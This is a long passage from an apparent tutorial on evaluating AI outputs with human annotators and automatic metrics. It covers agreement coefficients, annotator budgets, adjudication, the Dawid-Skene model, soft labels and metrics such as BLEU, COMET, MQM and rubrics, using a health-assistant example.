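Another option is a formula for large samples, which gives an interval of about 0.49 to 0.71 for the pharmacists' balanced sample and −0.08 to 0.25 for the skewed one. The second interval includes zero, so the pharmacists' agreement on the skewed sample may be no better than chance. Their agreement specific to "unsafe" is also uncertain, at roughly 0.09 to 0.38, because it depends on only 45 replies. A more precise figure would require more replies that at least one annotator considers unsafe.

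Small samples can produce very wide intervals around kappa. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) used three annotators, and each pair had 40 articles in common. One pair had a kappa of 0.47, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial" agreement. The other pairs had kappas of 0.83 and 0.90. Combining all 120 articles gave a kappa of 0.74 and a narrower interval of 0.60 to 0.85.

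These intervals account for chance in the choice of replies but not in the choice of annotators, because every resample uses labels from the same two pharmacists. To find out whether other pharmacists would agree as closely, the evaluator needs more annotators.

### Testing annotators against themselves

Annotators don't always agree with their own earlier labels. To measure this, an evaluator has them label some items again after a delay and calculates the agreement between the two rounds. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language processing reported such a test.

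Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked people to label 96 texts as hateful or not, and to label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 annotators who passed every attention check gave the same label both times in 74.5% of cases on average, for a kappa of 0.49. They agreed with one another on 64.2% of labels. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore come from individuals labelling inconsistently.

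When individual annotators labelled the same texts twice, they repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their labels. Someone guessing between two options would repeat about half, so 20% suggests that the annotator reversed the labels in one round. Abercrombie and colleagues had shuffled the order of the answer options, which may have caused confusion. Half of the texts appeared in a different language the second time, but this didn't lower consistency overall.

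The delay before relabelling has to be long enough for annotators to forget their first answers. Earlier research cited in *Consistency is Key* found that consistency fell as the gap grew. Abercrombie and colleagues saw no clear further decline after two weeks, although they had few data points. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* saw repeated pairs of responses in reverse order, which also made it harder to answer from memory. Relabelling takes time and money, so *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a measure based on transitivity instead. An annotator who ranks one reply above a second, and the second above a third, should also rank the first above the third.

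Self-agreement is a useful check on annotators but weak evidence of why they disagree. People with settled views should repeat their labels, so *Consistency is Key* tested whether self-agreement could help explain disagreement. It used 200 items from four tasks, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Sixteen people repeated their own labels 74.2% of the time and agreed with others 66.7% of the time. Two experts then judged whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their judgments did not explain the pattern of agreement. The experts also had trouble agreeing with each other, with agreement scores between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

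Agreement can also vary within a single task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then do it again months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. A single score for the whole task would have hidden this difference.

### What agreement cannot show

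A high coefficient may come from annotators who share a mistake, like the two who thought St John's wort was harmless. It may also come from the guidelines. An instruction such as "nearly all of these replies are safe, so choose 'unsafe' only if you are certain" would probably increase raw agreement by discouraging annotators from reporting what they noticed. James warns that tight deadlines can have a similar effect, because hurried people rely on the same superficial cues.

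Annotators may agree because they did not work independently. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The paper links the longer gaps to academic pressure on the annotators in later batches. But people who label the same tweet at the same time may also be sitting together and talking, so an evaluator who sees a kappa of 0.98 should check whether the annotators worked separately.

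Easy items can inflate agreement too. If the makers added 800 obviously safe replies to the skewed sample and both pharmacists passed them all, raw agreement would rise from 80% to 96% and AC1 from 0.74 to 0.96. Even kappa would double, from 0.09 to 0.18. Agreement specific to "unsafe" would stay at 0.20, because the pharmacists would agree no better on which replies were unsafe.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the labels are bad. Pressing the psychiatrists to agree on how clearly a chatbot should state its limits would have raised the coefficient but hidden a real difference of opinion. An evaluator can't tell from the coefficient whether to correct such differences or preserve them.

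### What to report

A reader needs to know how many annotators and items there were, how often annotators used each label, and which coefficient the evaluator calculated, with its confidence interval. The report should also give the agreement specific to each label, and state whether the annotators had discussed the items first. For the pharmacists' skewed sample, it could read:

> Two pharmacists independently labelled the same 200 replies, drawn at random from last month's conversations. Each marked 25 replies (12.5%) unsafe. Before any discussion, they agreed on 160 replies (80%), marking 155 safe and 5 unsafe. On the other 40, only one pharmacist marked the reply unsafe. Cohen's kappa was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Specific agreement was 0.89 for "safe" and 0.20 for "unsafe".

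With these counts, a reader who prefers AC1 or overlap can calculate it without asking for the data.

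## How many annotators to use and what to do when they disagree

Suppose the makers of the health assistant can afford 1,000 labels. Buying one label on each of 1,000 replies would cover more of what users ask, but the makers couldn't see how annotators disagree about any of them. To see that, they could instead buy ten labels on each of 100 replies.

### Many items or many annotators

Two groups of researchers seem to give opposite advice on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to rank translation systems. Three professional translators had marked the errors in each system's version of 181 documents. The researchers simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study agreed with every significant difference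 in the first. One rating on each of *n* documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many. But Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the best designs often had more than ten annotators per item.

Much of the conflict comes from what each group measured. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score. If annotators err independently, the variance of an average is

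σ²(items) / *N* + σ²(annotators) / *NK*

where *N* is the number of items and *K* the number of annotators per item. The first σ² measures how much items differ from one another, and the second how much annotators differ about the same item. With a fixed budget, *NK* is constant, so the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the labels. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, so one label per item is best. Suppose 20% of all labels are "unsafe" and half of the variance lies between replies. The standard error of that 20% is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 replies and one label each, but 3.0 points with 100 replies and ten labels each.

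One label per reply is not enough when the evaluator wants to know how people divide over each reply, because a reply that splits people 60/40 will look unanimous. With ten labels, the observed share is typically off by about 15 percentage points, and with 100 by about 5.

Pandita and colleagues tested one metric of each kind. The first was accuracy against the majority vote, and the second was total variation, which adds up the differences between a model's share of answers for each label and the annotators' share. They fitted a simulator to real labels and used it to generate answers from annotators and two models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the annotators, while model B's distribution had random noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest budget that could show, at the usual 5% significance level, that A was better.

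| Data behind the simulation | Majority-vote accuracy: labels needed (annotators per item) | Total variation: labels needed (annotators per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

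The two groups mostly agree on majority-vote accuracy. The exception has 12 possible labels, so a few votes may not show which label is most common.

There are reasons to be cautious about the large numbers in the last column. Five hundred labels at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the noise affected model B on every item. A real assistant might be worse only on drug interactions, and six conversations might not include any about them. Each simulated model also gave as many answers per item as there were annotators, so some of the benefit of more annotators may come from sampling the models more often. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of annotators for total variation was between 1 and 8 on all five datasets. They could not afford to collect new labels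 to check the results.

The best design can differ even between metrics built from the same scores. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) includes a metric that counts the items on which model A comes closer to the annotators than model B. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins that item, and it still wins if more labels move its error to 0.11. The extra labels don't change the count, so extra items help more. Mean absolute error changes with every such shift, so it gains more from extra labels per item. Pandita and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. The best number of annotators for counting wins was 1 on two datasets but between 20 and 80 on the other three.

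These simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, one strict annotator may label hundreds of replies and push them all towards "unsafe". In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of who gave each label. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. For mean absolute error, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100, with the budget still at 1,000 labels. On toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20, and the budget doubled from 500 to 1,000 labels. The researchers tried no more than 100 annotators per item, so the best number for the conversations could be higher.

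Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to measure agreement with the majority and more annotators to capture the range of opinion. The makers of the health assistant want to do both, so they could buy one label on each of 800 replies and ten on each of another 20. The 800 would give a reasonable estimate of how often replies are unsafe, and the 20 would show whether people disagree about them.

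Assigning the work carefully doesn't require any more ratings. Riley and colleagues found that rankings were far more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document than when versions were assigned freely, and about twice as stable for English to German. This helps because a harsh translator then marks down every system alike. If the makers are comparing two versions of the assistant, the same pharmacist should judge both replies to each question.

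### Adjudication

When annotators label a reply differently, the evaluator can use adjudication, which means settling each disagreement individually. The annotators first label the replies independently, and the evaluator saves those labels. The annotators then read each other's reasons and discuss the replies they disagreed about. If they still disagree, someone else decides and records why. When the same disagreement keeps coming up, the evaluator adds a rule to the guidelines.

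Adjudication works best when one annotator knows a fact that the others have missed, as in the St John's wort example. It works badly when no fact is missing, as with the psychiatrists who disagreed about what a chatbot owes its users, because the most senior or most stubborn person may win and the gold label won't show that this happened. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) notes that the usual practice is to count any label an annotator gives up in discussion as an error. That would include labels given up out of politeness. Adjudicators should therefore be free to record that they reached no consensus.

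### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

Voting is cheaper, and it becomes more reliable with more annotators as long as their mistakes are independent. If each annotator mislabels 20% of replies, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, the majority of five 5.8%, and the majority of eleven 1.2%. But more votes don't correct a mistake that most annotators share, and a reply that six of ten annotators called unsafe gets the same label as one that all ten called unsafe.

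A vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. An evaluator could give more weight to the accurate ones, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct labels, which are what the evaluator is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for patient records. Their method estimates the labels and the error rates together:

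1. Start with a guess at the probability that each reply is unsafe, such as the share of annotators who said so.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and estimate how common unsafe replies are. Also estimate two rates for each annotator: how often they call unsafe replies unsafe, and how often they call safe replies unsafe.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probabilities for each reply. For each possible true label, multiply its overall frequency by the chance that each annotator would have answered as they did. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
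4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of step 3 that fits the health assistant well. Suppose 20% of replies are unsafe, and three annotators have these rates:

| | Calls unsafe replies "unsafe" | Calls safe replies "unsafe" | Label for this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
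| Second annotator | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| Third annotator | 90% | 20% | Safe |

If the reply is unsafe, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If it is safe, the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the reply is unsafe is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three annotators called it unsafe. Those two often call safe replies unsafe, and the third seldom misses an unsafe reply.

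The method also works when some annotators are poor. An annotator who labels 90% of replies unsafe, regardless of whether they are, has no effect on the result. One who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided that most of the others are reliable. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowdworkers' labels of word meanings and obtained a probability for every label at less than half the cost of using trained annotators.

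Some replies are harder to judge than others, and the original method doesn't account for this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that does. It models the chance of a correct label as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is close to zero, even a very able annotator is right only about half the time.

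Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. This assumption is the method's most serious weakness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unsafe. A pharmacist catches all 100 and raises no false alarms. Two other annotators catch the same 40 and miss the same 60, all of which involve drug interactions. Starting from the majority vote, the method estimates that these two are never wrong and that the pharmacist raises a false alarm on 60 of the 960 replies it counts as safe. These estimates fit the labels perfectly, so collecting more labels from the same three people would not correct them. Including some replies whose labels an expert has checked would help.

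The method also assumes that each reply has one true label, so an annotator with a different but defensible view of what counts as unsafe will appear to have a high error rate.

### Soft labels

The evaluator can also leave a disagreement unresolved and record the share of annotators who chose each label, which is called a soft label. If six of ten annotators call a reply unsafe, its soft label is 60% unsafe and 40% safe. The evaluator can then test whether a model, such as a filter that screens the assistant's replies, predicts those percentages.

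Cross-entropy is a common metric. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of *q*, the cross-entropy for this reply is −[0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)], and lower is better. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares.

| Model's probability of "unsafe" | Right by majority vote? | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | No | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.10 |
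| 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.78 |

Suppose six in ten annotators consider a reply unsafe, and three models estimate the probability that it is unsafe as 0.45, 0.55 and 0.99. Scored against the majority vote, 0.55 and 0.99 are equally correct and 0.45 is wrong. Scored against the soft label of 0.6, 0.99 is far worse than 0.55 and also worse than 0.45, because it implies near certainty about a reply that four in ten annotators considered safe.

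Cross-entropy has two problems. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 here but would score 0 on a reply that all the annotators agreed about, so even a perfect model scores worse on a collection with more disagreement. A model that is completely certain of "unsafe" also gets an infinite score if one annotator disagrees. Manhattan distance avoids both problems. For ratings on a scale, Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone gave a reply 4 out of 5, predicting 5 gives a distance of 1 and predicting 1 gives a distance of 3.

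Soft labels are most useful when the evaluator wants to know how opinions divide, such as how many users would find a reply frightening. They are least useful when annotators disagree because of carelessness, since the labels preserve mistakes along with opinions. They are also imprecise when few people have voted. If six out of ten annotators vote "unsafe", the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

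### Separating mistakes from valid variation

All of these methods work better if the evaluator knows which disagreements come from mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues developed a way to find out. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they read everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names attached, and marked whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

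In one pair of statements, the first says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator initially decided that the second statement followed from the first, but later rejected this label, as did everyone else. Two chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and both stood by it. The fourth saw a contradiction but later changed their mind, so this label also counted as an error, although two of the other annotators found the explanation for it reasonable.

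By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels on the 500 pairs were errors. Removing the choices that annotators rejected themselves raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some increase was likely, since the procedure removes unpopular labels. But after annotators removed their own errors, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the variation remained. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so other collections may contain less variation.

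The procedure detects labels that people no longer defend, which are not always the wrong ones. The two annotators who thought St John's wort was harmless might still defend that explanation a month later, unless the pharmacist's explanation persuaded them. The procedure is also slow, as the four annotators spent about 41 hours each, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and check the explanations instead. Three of the four models found a justification for every label on every pair, whereas people had justified an average of 1.76 of the three labels, so it was mostly left to the checking step to decide which labels were valid.

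Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat disagreement as measurement error and divide it into parts. An annotator's tendency to give the correct label is

*Y*\* = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label of item *j*, and βⱼ is the difficulty the item poses for everyone, as the reply about giving "him" another tablet does. ρᵢ covers annotator *i*'s lasting traits, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ covers temporary conditions on occasion *t*, such as tiredness at the end of a shift. If people can validly differ, the model replaces μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the difference between annotator *i*'s settled reading of the item and the shared one. Separating δᵢⱼ from a passing lapse requires the same person to judge the same item more than once.

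Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether one shared truth fits the data. They used the second-round judgments from VariErr to estimate how much acceptance of an explanation depended on the item, the explanation's writer, its judge, and the pairing of writer and judge. If there is one truth and some items are hard, most of the variation should come from the items. If people hold different truths, some pairs should consistently accept each other's explanations and others should not.

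The standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairings and 0.13 for writers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but the evidence looks more mixed. Under their formula for individual truths, writers and pairings should matter much more than items, but they mattered less. The figure for judges may only mean that some were more lenient than others, and there were just four of them. Chew and colleagues call the test evidence towards valid variation, not proof of it, since two people may agree because they share a bad habit or the same training.

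### Can models predict who will disagree?

If disagreement follows a pattern, a model should be able to learn it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to do this, called "learning with disagreements". Fifteen teams worked with up to four datasets. Three covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, and whether two questions mean the same thing, and the fourth contained the first-round labels from VariErr. Teams predicted the soft label for each item in one task and each annotator's choice in the other. To score the soft-label predictions, the organisers replaced the cross-entropy they had used in earlier years with Manhattan and Wasserstein distances.

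Opt-ICL, the team that came first in both tasks, fine-tuned a language model, then gave it as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible and had it predict how that person would label a new item. The top three teams all built their soft labels by predicting each annotator's labels and combining the predictions. Annotators' earlier labels helped Opt-ICL a great deal, but their demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, did find nationality and ethnicity helpful.

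Predicting how individual annotators would label an item was still hard when there were many annotators. The irony dataset had 506, and Opt-ICL got 28.9% of their labels wrong. Always guessing the most common label got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. Results were much better on the two datasets with only four annotators, where the leading teams also used the annotators' written explanations. The makers of a health assistant would not have such explanations for a new reply until someone had labelled it. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether a model could predict the views of someone new.

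### One standard or many

Some people think evaluators should choose one standard and hold to it. The assistant either sends a reply or doesn't, and engineers have to decide whether to fix a fault even when only 40% of annotators see one. Husain and Shankar prefer a single expert with the final say for this kind of practical reason. A single standard also lets evaluators judge similar replies the same way.

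Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue instead that evaluators should preserve disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the diversity of human values. They cite research on two datasets of people's preferences between AI replies, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases came from pure error. A majority vote would erase the rest. If two of every ten annotators belong to a group that sees insults the others miss, they can be outvoted on every example, and 1,000 gold labels may contain no trace of their view.

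Xu, Santosh and Plank accept that some settings need one decision, and compare these to a court, which issues a single binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. An evaluator can similarly keep every label and set a threshold, such as blocking any reply that 30% of annotators call unsafe. Supporters of a single standard can fairly answer that this threshold is one too, and that someone had to choose it. But it takes account of a minority, and the makers can lower it when a mistake could kill someone.

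Soft labels don't fully protect minorities either. If a reply insults a group that makes up 10% of annotators, and only they flag it, it gets the same soft label as a harmless reply that a random 10% flagged carelessly. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs to know who gave each label, which is why Xu, Santosh and Plank want datasets to include individual labels. Publishing these labels alongside personal details could identify annotators, so evaluators may have to restrict access to the data.

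The case for preserving disagreement is strongest when the label records how a reply affects people, such as whether it frightens or insults them, and much weaker for questions of fact. Once a pharmacist has confirmed that a dose is dangerous, annotators' votes that it is harmless are not evidence that it is safe, though they may show that users would make the same mistake.

### Who the annotators are

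A larger group of annotators gives a more precise estimate of what people like them think, but the estimate will still be wrong about the assistant's users if the annotators differ from them. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend borrowing methods from surveys: defining the population, recruiting set numbers from each part of it, and using several channels to reach people whom one channel would miss.

An evaluator can correct for an unbalanced group of annotators by weighting their answers. Suppose half of an assistant's users are over 65, but only two of the ten annotators are. Both older annotators and two of the eight younger ones find a reply confusing. The unweighted share is 40%, so the majority label is "clear". Giving each age group half the weight raises the share to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 25% = 62.5%, and the majority label becomes "confusing". But half the weight rests on two people. If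 one of them had answered differently, the share would have been 37.5% and the label would have stayed "clear", so the evaluator should recruit more older annotators before relying on the result.

Weighting by age helps only if age is related to the answer, and the LeWiDi-2025 results suggest that demographic details can be a poor guide to how someone will label an item. For the health assistant, it may matter more whether annotators have a chronic illness, care for a small child or take several medicines. The makers can ask about these when they recruit. Questions about doses and drug interactions should go to people trained to answer them, whatever share of users they represent.

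## Choosing a metric that fits the task

A metric can summarise the labels people have given, or score outputs directly without anyone reading them. Direct scoring is much cheaper, but it needs something to check each output against. Depending on the task, this may be a correct answer, an example of a good answer, a list of errors or criteria, or another system's output. If the output is software, the evaluator can run it.

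### Matching a correct answer

Exact match is the share of outputs that are identical to the correct answer. Suppose the makers of the health assistant ask it how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in 24 hours, and the correct answer is "8". Exact match accepts "8" but rejects "eight" and "no more than 8".

To avoid this, evaluators often have a program extract the number and compare only that. But then "take 8 tablets now" also counts as correct, although it is four times the usual maximum for a single dose. Exact match works best when the format prevents such differences, as in multiple choice.

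### Comparing the output with an example

Most questions have many good answers. Evaluators can have a person write one of them, called a reference, and measure how much of its wording the output shares. BLEU does this for translations:

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. *B*, a penalty for short outputs, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the output in words. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, measures how much of the reference the output covers. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output.

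Suppose two models translate a medicine leaflet, and the reference is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol."

| | "Do take this medicine with alcohol." | "Avoid drinking while you are on this drug." |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 6 of 6 | 1 of 8 |
| Matching two-word sequences | 4 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Matching three-word sequences | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Matching four-word sequences | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
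| Length penalty | 0.85 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The first translation gives patients the opposite of the leaflet's advice, and the second is correct. Evaluators normally calculate BLEU from the total matches over a whole collection, so one odd sentence matters less. But word overlap is poor at detecting a missing "not" and at giving credit for a good paraphrase. A related metric, chrF, has the same two weaknesses, although it compares short sequences of characters and so gives some credit when "medicines" replaces "medicine".

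### Predicting what people would say

Learned metrics are designed to compare meanings instead of words. COMET-22, for example, is a neural network that converts the original text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers and predicts a quality score from them. Its developers trained it on scores that people had given to earlier translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" The metric should predict a low score for this translation, such as 25%.

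Learned metrics can miss small errors that change the facts, such as a wrong name. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested this by corrupting the references and leaving the translations unchanged. One corrupted reference, for example, replaced the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso. A translation should score lower against the corrupted reference, but two recent learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, scored it higher in 27% and 23% of cases. chrF scored it higher in 98% of cases, with an average rise of 43 points out of 100. Changing a name could hardly cause such a large rise on its own, so the corrupted references may also have differed from the originals in other ways.

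### Marking errors and weighing them

Experts can find mistakes that these metrics miss. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a method for evaluating translations, an annotator marks each error, names its type and grades its severity. As Lavie and colleagues explain, annotators usually deduct 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", an annotator might count "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one, for a score of −6.

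A translation with six slightly clumsy phrases would also score −6, although it would not mislead readers. A simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA) partly avoids this problem. Annotators mark minor and major errors without naming their types, then choose an overall score from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). They can therefore give "I don't speak Spanish!" a lower score than the clumsy translation, but the score again depends on their personal standards.

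Both methods are expensive. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators for that year's Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) marked 561,481 errors in 48 systems' translations.

Expert marking has also shown that the human reference is not always the best translation. WMT's annotators mark errors in the reference as well as in the machine translations. Kim and colleagues found that the reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three they examined in 2024. Depending on the languages and the year, between 19% and 87% of reference passages contained at least one error. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference can therefore penalise a system for improving on it.

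### Scoring against a list of criteria

For open-ended questions, such as those about health, evaluators can write a rubric for each question. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. An LLM judge decides which criteria the reply meets. The reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

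Suppose a user's father has crushing chest pain, and the rubric looks like this:

| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | No |
| Says that the father should not drive | +4 | No | Yes |
| Explains what might be wrong | +3 | No | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | +3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | No | No |
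| Score | | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |

Both replies score 50%, but only the first tells the user to call an ambulance. The second reply's points on less important criteria make up for a mistake that could kill the father. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written software, deals with this problem by giving zero to any solution that fails a compulsory criterion.

Compulsory criteria suit faults that nothing else can make up for. But they make the score very sensitive to labelling errors, since one wrong "no" overrides all the other criteria. Weighting can't help with a fault that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

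### Choosing between two outputs

Some qualities, such as how clear or reassuring a reply is, are hard to rate on a scale but easy to compare. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees two replies to the same question and chooses the better one or calls a tie. If the new version of the health assistant wins 55 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 15, its win rate is 62.5%, with each tie counting as half a win.

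A win rate shows which version people prefer, not whether either is good enough. If both versions recommend a dangerous dose, one of them can still win for explaining it more clearly. Win rates also don't measure how much better the winner is. A version that is slightly friendlier on 90 questions about colds and dangerously wrong on 10 about drug interactions could win 90% of the time.

### How to evaluate a metric

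Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human scores. Suppose people give two translations of the same text 90 and 60 points, and a metric gives them 80 and 70. The metric ranks the translations in the same order as people do but understates the difference. Researchers can repeat this comparison for many pairs of translations, or average each translation system's scores and check whether the metric and the annotators rank the systems in the same order.

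The yearly WMT evaluation does both. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to collect human scores from 0 to 100, with annotators marking the errors and seeing three translations at once. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces the official results for eight language pairs, including these:

| Metric | Agreement on single translations | Agreement on systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
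| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, no reference | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU (BLEU with words split into smaller parts) | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |

The first column of numbers is the correlation between differences in the metric's scores and differences in people's scores, across pairs of translations of the same text. The second is "soft pairwise accuracy", which checks whether the metric and the annotators rank the same system higher in each pair. It also accounts for certainty, so a metric scores lower if it shows a clear difference between two systems where people's scores show almost none.

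The two columns use different scales, so a metric that scored at random would get about 0 in the first and about 0.5 in the second. Even so, LLM judges have a large lead on single translations and a small one on systems, where the much older chrF is only 0.034 behind. chrF might be a reasonable choice for comparing translation systems, but an LLM judge would be much better for finding individual bad translations.

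A metric that misjudges single outputs can still rank systems well, because averaging over many outputs cancels most of its random errors. Suppose one health assistant's replies are always 5 points better than another's on a 100-point scale, and the metric's errors on each reply are random, with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single question, the metric will score the better assistant's reply higher only 57% of the time. If its scores are averaged over 500 questions, the better assistant will have the higher average more than 99.9% of the time.

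Errors that favour one system do not cancel out. If the metric also gives the worse assistant 6 extra points for writing longer replies, it will usually rank that assistant first, and asking more questions will only make the wrong result look more certain. Something similar can happen when developers build translation systems to score well on a particular metric. When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the 2025 results without some of these systems, COMET-22's agreement with human judgements of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed.

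The 2025 results also show why it helps to include a deliberately bad metric. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judgments of translation systems better than any other metric, scoring 0.849. But on single translations it scored 0.489, slightly below the 0.494 of a metric that used only the translation, without the original text. That metric had no way to check accuracy, so GPT-4.1's score was poor evidence that it could judge whether a single translation was accurate.

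LLM judges led on both measures in 2026. The models had improved, but WMT had also changed how it measured agreement on single translations and how it collected human scores, so it is unclear from the two years' figures how much of the gain came from better judges.

A metric that works on one kind of text may fail on another. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared eight models' translations of the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and found almost no correlation between BLEU's rankings and human rankings. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto but did moderately well in the other direction.

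A high correlation can also occur by chance when few systems are compared. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared people's and metrics' rankings of three systems in two West African languages. For Fongbe, BLEU and chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words, ranked the systems in the same order as people did. For Hausa, both metrics ranked Claude first, while people preferred GPT-4o. A random ranking of three systems would match people's ranking one time in six.

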